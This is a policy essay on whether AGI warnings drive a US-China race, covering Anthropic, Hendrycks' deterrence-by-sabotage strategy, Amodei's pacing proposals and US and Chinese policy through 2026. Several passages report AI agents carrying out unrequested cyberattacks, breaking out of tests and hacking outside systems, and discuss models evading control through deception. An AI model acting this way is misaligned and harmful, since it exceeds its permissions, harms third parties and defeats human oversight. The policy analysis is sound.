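Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that an American lead would help with safety, because if Chinese companies are close behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments may avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, and that tighter chip controls and action against copying American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

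Anthropic also argued that Chinese developers were less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. When government testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show that a larger American lead would make Chinese labs more careful. It might make them less careful, because a developer that is far behind has more to gain from skipping safety work.

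Anthropic objected to the word "race", arguing that there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. The advantage it describes is therefore less permanent than the one Aschenbrenner describes. An official may not notice the difference, since both recommend that the United States extend its lead over China.

### Sabotage as an alternative to racing

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They agree that superintelligence could be decisive, but expect rivals to stop any state that tries to get it alone. Such a project would threaten other states because its builder might either dominate them or lose control of the AI, so those states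 would have reason to sabotage it, by secretly degrading its training runs or, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and make those centres more transparent to rivals.

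The other two parts of the strategy are nonproliferation and competitiveness. For nonproliferation, governments would protect model weights from theft, have AI companies block malicious uses, and track advanced chips, partly through features that report the chips' location. The main aim is to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Competitiveness means adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces, and making advanced chips at home in case of a crisis over Taiwan.

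Deterrence of this kind becomes harder as states place more value on dominating their rivals. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 3, domination at 4, and having its project wrecked at 1. If *q* is the probability that sabotage succeeds, trying to dominate is worth 4 − 3*q*, so restraint is better when *q* is above one third. If the state instead values domination at 10, sabotage has to succeed more than about 78 percent of the time to deter it. These numbers are made up, and rivals would also have more reason to sabotage a project that promised a larger advantage. Still, persuading officials that AGI is decisive could make them less willing to give it up, even if they expect an attack.

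The strategy also depends on governments recognising AGI's strategic importance. A government that thinks AGI is ordinary software has no reason to threaten a rival's data centres, and the rival has no reason to fear such a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore need officials to hold the belief behind the attention hazard, but they give officials a reason not to race. The strategy is weakest where governments must distinguish being competitive from seeking dominance, because a foreign intelligence service could mistake a company's commercial data centre for part of a bid for superintelligence.

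### Slower progress without losing the lead

By September 2026, Amodei had decided that more safety work was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, for two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its successors, which made progress much faster. Second, in the incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, a large group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

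He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. But with current models, he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Under the plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

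But in a passage of the essay quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei also warned about China. He agreed with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous for everyone, not only Americans. He wrote that Chinese projects would take risks with control that American companies were avoiding, and that if those projects succeeded anyway, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bessent had said days earlier that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026).

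According to Bauschard, the essay's plan lets democracies slow down only for as long as their companies' lead lasts. In May, Anthropic had estimated that lead at several months or more, which may not cover the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. Using up the lead would also create the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic fears. The plan therefore depends on a longer lead, an agreement with China, or both. Accordingly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to negotiate with China about safety while keeping its export controls.

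The November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. Amodei also wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He conceded that a leading company can set a better example but "also accelerates the field" by being ahead.

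Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public, so limits that preserved the companies' current ranking would benefit it even if Amodei's fears were sincere.

OpenAI's position has changed in a similar way. In July 2024, Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and set out steps to make sure democracies prevailed over their authoritarian rivals (Ma, 2024). In October 2026, he described three ways to govern superintelligence to his staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the same meeting, lists them as an international inspection agency, a merger of the leading labs, and a company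 so far ahead that it could stop its competitors. Altman reportedly called the last one the "Eliezer plan", after Yudkowsky. He rejected it and preferred an international agency, but told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind in the meantime.

The following month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had proposed shared limits on AI development. Altman and Brockman adopted the proposal a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

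Altman and Brockman argued that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. But Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, a company that doubts its rivals has little reason to hold back.

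The post is still unusual in warning a government that even perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that wants what its makers intended, "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this view, solving the technical problem of alignment wouldn't be enough to make superintelligence safe for a government to acquire.

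The arguments therefore encourage different beliefs:

| Argument | AGI is decisive | Its builder can control it | A rival is close |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Strengthens | Strengthens, since the problem is hard but solvable | Strengthens, mainly because of theft |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Strengthens | Weakens | Matters less, since a rival can sabotage a project without being close to AGI itself |
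| Amodei | Strengthens | Strengthens, provided that developers take enough time | Strengthens, though chip controls could widen the gap |
| OpenAI in November 2026 | Takes AI's importance to national security for granted | Weakens for AI far beyond human ability | Strengthens for rival companies |

An official who accepts everything in *Situational Awareness* has good reason to race to build AGI. Amodei encourages much the same beliefs, but asks the leader to use some of its lead to proceed more cautiously. That request only makes sense to an official who also accepts that controlling AGI takes time, and listeners seem most likely to miss that part of a warning.

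### Would a lead become power?

Some critics doubt that AGI would let its first builder dominate. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and concludes that it wouldn't automatically bring a country geopolitical dominance. This is because a government would have to use AGI for specific valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply or better than the alternatives, which might not always happen.

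CNAS describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. Some of these could weaken the country that built AGI, because an uncontrolled system could harm it and AGI could disrupt its society. CNAS recommends programmes to limit the harm from that disruption.

CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* argues that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit unless the winner has a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI leads to a goal such as profit or success in war. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that American policy came to rest on the fear that China would gain "unspecified advantages" by reaching AGI first.

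Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had more AI in its factories and vehicles. He argues that a lead is dangerous when it lets one side do something the other can't counter. For instance, a Chinese system might be able to break into American weapons when American systems couldn't detect the attack or recover from it. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained crews, which a country doesn't get by building AI models that score higher on tests.

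Hendrycks and colleagues say AI might find submarines, locate mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Any of these could undermine nuclear deterrence and give one state what they call a strategic monopoly. A lead in AI could also be very valuable without being decisive. Under what they call "subnuclear dominance", a state gains sweeping advantages, perhaps through a cyberweapon that destroys a rival's infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence survives.

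Bauschard's point about factories still applies, since somebody would have to build the sensors and interceptors. A supporter of racing can reply that superintelligence would speed up manufacturing too. But Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI that can overcome every other limit on national power. He thinks Amodei imagines systems that might escape human control in one part of the essay and systems that stay obedient to governments in another.

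Superintelligence may also not arrive soon. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, accepts that it would transform geopolitics and could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power. But he adds that it "is not a given".

A government that doubts AGI would be decisive may still compete for it. Even though AGI might not bring dominance, CNAS recommends that the United States keep its technology from helping Chinese AI, run an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal AGI if China gets it first. A government that treated AGI as ordinary software might race less, but it could also neglect the danger of losing control of it.

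### Critics who accept the stakes

Other critics grant that AGI may be decisive but think racing for it is a mistake. Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, argues in *Against Aschenbrenner* that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and wants it to keep pace, but he opposes an overwhelming lead because China might act before that lead became permanent. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects.

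This objection, like the one in *The Manhattan Trap*, becomes stronger the more decisive AGI seems. People who want a large lead for safety therefore have to explain how the United States would get through the period when China could anticipate that lead.

Uncertainty could make that period worse. The Perry World House collection considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous time before AGI or from the race itself. CNAS adds that AGI might not arrive at a single, observable moment. That is a problem for deterrence by sabotage, because a government has to decide which foreign project is dangerous and when to act. It may be too late if it waits for clear proof, or it may attack a project that was never close to AGI if it acts on weak evidence.

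### Speaking to officials in their own terms

Hendrycks and colleagues defend looking at AI through what they call a "national security lens". They compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which can add to a country's power and also cause mass destruction. They argue that the common comparisons to electricity and the printing press leave out the danger. Borrowing the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's phrase "thinking about the unthinkable", they also argue that strategists shouldn't avoid the subject because it is disturbing.

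They also think that governments already see AI as a means to military dominance, and that voluntary pauses or attempts to keep governments out can't change this. If so, staying silent about AGI's power would achieve little, and officials wouldn't hear the reasons for restraint. This is a good argument for explaining the danger to officials who already believe AI could bring military dominance. It is weaker for officials who haven't thought about AGI, and it was probably weaker still before ChatGPT.

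The history in the paper suggests that playing down a technology can also backfire. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

Amodei gives a different reason for speaking openly. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He therefore expects detailed published analyses of the danger to improve public oversight, since officials can't require safeguards against dangers that nobody has explained to them.

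The choice of terms still matters, because comparing AGI to nuclear weapons may suggest that whoever owns it decides when to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues guard against this by listing uncontrolled AI as a national-security threat alongside hostile states and terrorists. Amodei also warns about losing control, but a hawkish reader can use his agreement with Bessent against him. Within days of the September essay, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) praised Trump's instincts on AI over Amodei's plan. Leavy could accept everything Amodei had written about the danger of a Chinese lead and still reject the slowdown.

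## How the United States government took up the race, 2023 to 2026

US government documents from 2023 onwards contain much about winning in AI but surprisingly little about AGI. The difference matters because only evidence that officials believed AGI would be decisive is good evidence for the attention hazard.

### Biden's two documents

In October 2023, President Biden set out eight principles for AI, starting with safety, in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). He wrote that rapid progress compelled the United States to lead, and that leading included building safeguards and promoting them abroad. The government would work on safety with other nations, "including our competitors". The principles do not describe a race or mention AGI.

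The order did treat loss of control as a real danger. It defined a new category of powerful general models, called dual-use foundation models, partly by the harm they could do, such as helping amateurs make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. People who worry about AGI had been warning about deception for years before the order made it part of a legal definition.

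The National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden issued a year later, is much more concerned with rivals. Its fundamental premise, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), is that advances at the frontier of AI would soon have significant effects on national security and foreign policy. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), Biden warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it was slow to use AI, and that without government support American companies might soon be unable to match those competitors' spending on research. In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024), Brainard, Biden's economic adviser, called keeping the lead in the most advanced models vital for national security.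 The memorandum never mentions China by name, but most of it is about how to outcompete China, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The memorandum also told agencies to test AI models for dangerous capabilities (White House, 2024). The AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. These tests would check whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour on its own or automate the development of other models that could. The National Security Agency was to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The Energy Department was to finish its first tests of a frontier model for nuclear and radiological risks within 30 days of getting access to it.

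Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, saw no conflict between safety and competition. According to CSIS, he argued that safety would let agencies move faster, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. This argument treats safety as a means of competing, and an official who values it for that reason has little reason to defend it once tests start to slow agencies down.

### The commission that asked for AGI

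Less than a month after the memorandum, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition conflates AGI with superintelligence. The commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others. None of the listed actions concerned testing the resulting system or keeping it under control.

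This is the clearest case of strategic-prize framing in the official record, and it contains almost nothing about the shared threat. But the commission only advises Congress. All 12 members approved the report, which also covered Taiwan, online shopping and medical devices, so the vote is weak evidence of how strongly each of them believed in AGI. The introduction to the executive summary lists AI with chips, aviation, batteries and robotics as industries China wants to dominate, and doesn't describe a Chinese AGI project.

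It is also unclear who persuaded the commission. The proposal came five months after *Situational Awareness*, which predicted a government AGI project. But one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, has advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company with an interest in government spending on AI.

Axios interviewed two of the commissioners in February for *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) and found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. At the time, neither the new administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much.

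### Dominance without AGI

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. A few days later, he ordered his advisers to write an action plan and to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

The following month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The legal scholar Gilad Abiri quotes the speech at some length in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Vance also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for their armed forces, surveillance and propaganda, and cautioned European allies against partnering with them. These complaints are about what rivals do with existing AI, so a listener who had never heard of AGI could agree with all of them.

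The AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance, but it relied mostly on wide use of American technology to win. The administration wanted to remove regulations, build data centres faster, discourage states from passing their own AI laws, and buy more AI, especially for the Pentagon. The plan also called for research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and for government tests of frontier models for national-security risks. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which sounds more like competition for market share than for a decisive strategic advantage.

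Some of Trump's officials rejected the idea that AGI was near. Transformer quotes one of them, the adviser Sriram Krishnan, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AI's progress in 2026 has made that claim much harder to defend, but the quote is good evidence of what one influential official believed at the time.

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order told the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to use them to train AI that would speed up discovery in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The mission is easy to mistake for a race to AGI because it is a big AI project and Trump compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, as the commission had done with its own proposal. The order didn't ask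 for AGI, though the same AI might help somebody build it.

Of these official texts, only the commission's report made AGI the goal. Biden's memorandum was about the most advanced models, which is fairly close to AGI. Trump's documents emphasized racing more but were further from the view that AGI is decisive.

### Who brought these ideas to the Biden White House

Transformer argues that the ideas that spread in Washington after ChatGPT's release shaped Biden's China strategy. Short timelines (AGI will arrive soon), fast takeoff (it will arrive suddenly) and decisive strategic advantage together implied that the United States had to do everything it could to keep China from reaching AGI first.

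A WIRED report cited by Transformer traces the chip controls of October 2022 to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and the former existential-risk researcher Jason Matheny. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, gave money to both CSET and RAND and funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Outside the government, Dario Amodei proposed in 2024 that democracies should scale up AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals, an idea he credited to a RAND draft.

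If Transformer's account is right, some of the people most worried about AI helped create a strategy of staying ahead of China. The account is critical, and the foundation is Transformer's main funder, so Transformer had no obvious reason to exaggerate the foundation's part.

But the administration imposed the chip controls a month before ChatGPT came out, so ideas that spread afterwards can't have caused them. Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, told ChinaTalk in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he became convinced AI would matter for international affairs between 2018 and 2020, when researchers found scaling laws, which describe how AI improves predictably with more computing power. He said that he and a few colleagues, including Chhabra, arrived at the White House in 2021 and spent two years getting the controls into place.

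Buchanan said the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". The administration had justified them by citing the chips' uses in nuclear weapons design and codebreaking. But some allies thought this did not fully explain reversing 25 years of trade policy, and CSIS concluded that the larger, mostly unstated reason had been the strategic importance of frontier AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts Sullivan's September 2022 announcement that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. According to an article excerpted in Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, he also organized a planning exercise that year on an AI arms race with China, and AGI may have been one of its scenarios.

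Buchanan's later interviews strongly suggest that AGI played a part in his thinking. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. By then he thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. He may have thought the controls were justified whether or not AGI came soon. He also had a reason to play down AGI when he spoke to ChinaTalk in late 2025. He wanted the Trump administration to keep the controls, and several of its officials thought AGI was far off.

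Buchanan's account supports Transformer's claim that a few people made a large difference. Most of Washington was thinking about Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and Buchanan recalled that few people cared about AI. As a participant, he may overrate his own group's influence, but nobody seems to have named another group of officials who pressed for the same policy so early.

But he remembers being persuaded by technical results rather than by a warning. He mentions a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, and then GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year. People concerned about AI safety influenced him mainly by publishing research that worked. In Bostrom's terms, this is closer to an idea hazard than an attention hazard, because the paper gave policymakers a new reason to believe that computing power would decide who led in AI.

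CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the Biden administration's export controls as half of a strategy. The other half was to expand American computing power and so reach AGI well before China. This is an analyst's reading of what planners were thinking. Among Biden's officials, Chhabra spoke more modestly, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, of keeping the advantage in chipmaking until China could make its own equipment, and Buchanan said that the lead in computing power only "buys us time".

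People who worry about AI would hope to spend the time gained by a lead on safety. Buchanan's main example of wasting that time was failing to adopt AI in the armed forces. He pointed out that the British and French invented the tank, but the Germans worked out how to use it. He hadn't forgotten safety, since he had also worked on the 2024 memorandum, with its tests for dangerous behaviour. Still, the argument for a lead had acquired military adoption as a second purpose, and people can keep making the argument for that purpose after safety is no longer a goal.

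### Rivalry and money

The rivalry with China began before the government took any interest in AGI. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, told the Carnegie Endowment that the turn towards competition began with the first Trump administration's security and defence strategies of 2017 and 2018. Buchanan calls the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, a supply-chain policy that anyone could support without believing in AGI. Samm Sacks, a China researcher, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

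Companies took that advice. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. When the administration asked for comments on its action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Several of Trump's AI appointees came from the same circle of companies and investors. Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been a managing director at Scale.

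But the companies disagreed about what winning required, so lobbying can't explain every policy. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said America would win by sharing its technology with the world. Nvidia had also opposed the original controls, but Buchanan's group got them through.

Nvidia did better under Trump. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, bypassed the bureaucracy by dealing with the president directly. When reporters asked in August 2025 whether Huang could sell China a weaker version of a powerful new chip, Trump replied, "I think he's coming to see me again about that." That December, Trump said he would approve exports of the H200, another advanced Nvidia chip. Sullivan called the decision "nuts".

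A government that thought AGI was decisive and that China was close behind would probably not want to sell China the chips to build it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* bases the case for selling them on the claim that AI progress had plateaued. Progress in 2026 has disproved that claim, but Brookings was right that the dispute depended on how soon people expected superintelligence. People who expect it soon want to withhold chips, and others may see China mainly as a market.

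David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, noted that the Trump administration still refused to send China the most advanced American chips, but he thought enforcement had weakened.

### How the race became an argument against regulation

Abiri calls the main political use of the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation said that America would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law.

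Lobbyists had already used the race with China to argue against AI regulation in California. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models before release, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website. A super PAC that the firm launched with Greg Brockman of OpenAI later raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that the PAC said would help China gain superiority in AI.

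People who warn about AI have made a version of this argument too. In 2023, Amodei told senators that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He also argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. A senator could have concluded that AI was very dangerous and that the United States should keep developing it. In 2025, Anthropic asked the government to find and remove regulatory barriers to rapid AI deployment and to build up its ability to test powerful systems.

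Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice fails even as a way to beat China, because it depends on three doubtful assumptions:

- **A lead will last.** By Abiri's account, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months.
- **Regulation slows companies down a lot.** Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create electric car companies such as Tesla and BYD.
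- **Moving faster makes a country safer.** Without oversight, Abiri argues, AI makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons later on, and eventually leads to AGI that nobody can control.

The third reply seems the most convincing, because a biological weapon or an uncontrolled AI would hurt Americans whichever country had the better models. The first reply can backfire. If America leads by only a few months, an official may conclude that it can't give up even one of them for safety tests. The comparison with cars is suggestive at best, since nobody feared that a year's delay in building electric cars would lose a war.

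Abiri also thinks the idea survives because it serves companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. That is probably true of many people, but some oppose regulation for other reasons. Dean Ball, who worked in Trump's White House, takes the technology more seriously than most officials do. He thinks superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons are a real threat, but he doesn't want to regulate AI yet. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic governments are meant to react to problems instead of anticipating them.

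The Regulation Sacrifice doesn't require anybody to believe in AGI, and Mark Zuckerberg used an early version of it to defend facial recognition in 2018. If AI safety advocates had stayed silent, the main difference might have been that companies had fewer proposed safety rules to use the argument against.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

In June 2026, ChinaTalk discussed a government letter that had made it illegal to export one of Anthropic's models or to let any foreigner use it, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't easily check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff were presumably foreign, so use of the model stopped.

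In the same summer, AI agents broke out of tests at several companies and hacked into outside systems. This did not immediately change President Trump's mind. In September, he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He also told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, pairs this remark with a similar one from Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, who feared that China would leap ahead and use AI to improve its weapons and attack American companies.

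Trump's sentence is nearly the same as Vladimir Putin's in 2017. It could describe a decisive strategic advantage, but Trump was rejecting the usual warnings about superintelligence that same month, so he probably didn't get the idea from them.

That month, *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) called the claim that any slowdown would cede the race to China a "self-serving con". Hyams, a former technology executive who sits on the board of a super PAC that supports AI guardrails, pointed out that the administration making this claim had reopened sales of Nvidia's chips to China. The administration is being inconsistent, but that doesn't prove that everyone who fears China is insincere, since some of them, such as Coons, didn't make the decision to sell the chips.

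On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. Three weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed the best-known fear about superintelligence. It is unclear from the name whether he wanted to build superintelligence or guard against it, but his choice of an intelligence chief to lead the task force suggests that he saw superintelligence at least partly as a security problem.

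In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two statements are compatible if he meant voluntary safeguards or a few narrow rules.

A new chip rule that took effect on the same day requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting time abroad on Nvidia chips that they couldn't import. The rule returned to Biden's approach of slowing China down, less than a year after Trump had agreed to sell China the H200. By December, Congress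 was considering even stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

Some members of Congress wanted to stop the race. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. This is a serious difficulty for any such ban, because waiting until a system is clearly superintelligent may be too late, and acting earlier means forbidding AI that people already use. In November, Casar made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Neither proposal had become law by early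 December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech.

### Hazard, delayed gain or both?

Without the advocates, the chip controls of 2022 would probably have come later or been narrower, since a few people pushed them through while their superiors were busy with other crises. Biden's officials would have been much less likely to write a definition that mentions models evading human control, or to order tests for whether models behave maliciously without being asked to. But Vance's speech and most of the Action Plan might have read much the same, because they rely on arguments about China that companies had been making since 2018.

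On this view, advocates influenced the Biden administration more than its successor, and pushed it toward both racing and caution. The best example is Biden's memorandum, which committed the government to keeping ahead in frontier AI and to testing it for the dangers that advocates had described. Nobody in that White House seems to have heard that AI is powerful but missed that it is dangerous, as the friend in Karnofsky's story does.

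Voters replaced officials who had understood both the strategic importance of AGI and its dangers with others who cared much less about safety. Trump could cancel Biden's executive order on AI by himself, but competition with China had the support of both parties and many companies. A warning may therefore do harm even when officials fully understand it, if their successors keep competing but abandon the caution. However, Trump also loosened part of the competitive policy by agreeing to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which one would not expect from a government intent on winning a race to AGI.

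The commission's proposal fits the attention hazard much better. The commission accepted that AGI would be powerful, ignored the danger and recommended a crash programme to build it. But an advisory body's recommendation is only a step towards building AGI. A year later, the government compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that mission had a goal other than AGI.

The events of autumn 2026 look more like a delayed gain from publicity. The Sanders and Casar bill treats superintelligence, a concept that a small group of writers developed, as a threat to everyone. Trump probably accepted guardrails more because of the summer's hacking incidents, and perhaps public opinion before the November elections, than because of any essay. Even so, an official who learns that AI agents have broken into a company needs someone to explain why it happened and what could come next. Safety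 researchers could do that because they had worked on the problem for years.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The chip rule is binding, but Trump's remarks about guardrails did not commit him to anything specific. He also made guardrails conditional on the United States staying close to or ahead of China, so American caution now depends partly on what US officials believe China is doing.

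## How China responded, and what the two governments agreed in 2026

A warning about AGI probably does the most harm if it persuades a rival government to start building it. Critics of *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that if Americans kept announcing, as Aschenbrenner had, that superintelligence would settle their contest with China, they might talk China into a race it would not otherwise have entered. These critics thought Beijing took AI much less seriously than Silicon Valley did and could be surprisingly cautious about powerful technologies. For example, it had jailed the scientist He Jiankui after he made the first gene-edited babies.

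A related prediction was that the Chinese state would mobilize once AI was obviously useful in America. That could happen regardless of what anyone wrote, so a Chinese crash programme would not by itself prove the critics right. But if China has no such programme, American warnings can't have caused one.

### What Beijing wants from AI

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, which Chan wrote a month earlier, describes Chinese developers competing instead to get more out of each chip, attract more users, and build AI into physical products. Alibaba, for instance, stores the numbers in its Qwen models less precisely, which can halve the memory they need. Most leading Chinese models are free to download, and their cumulative downloads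 have overtaken those of American models. ByteDance has launched a phone whose assistant operates apps by itself, and several companies are racing to mass-produce humanoid robots.

Government policy encourages much of this through the AI+ Initiative and the latest five-year plan, which makes robots and other AI-controlled machines a target industry. The shortage of advanced chips also gives companies a reason to specialize in efficient models, whatever they believe about AGI.

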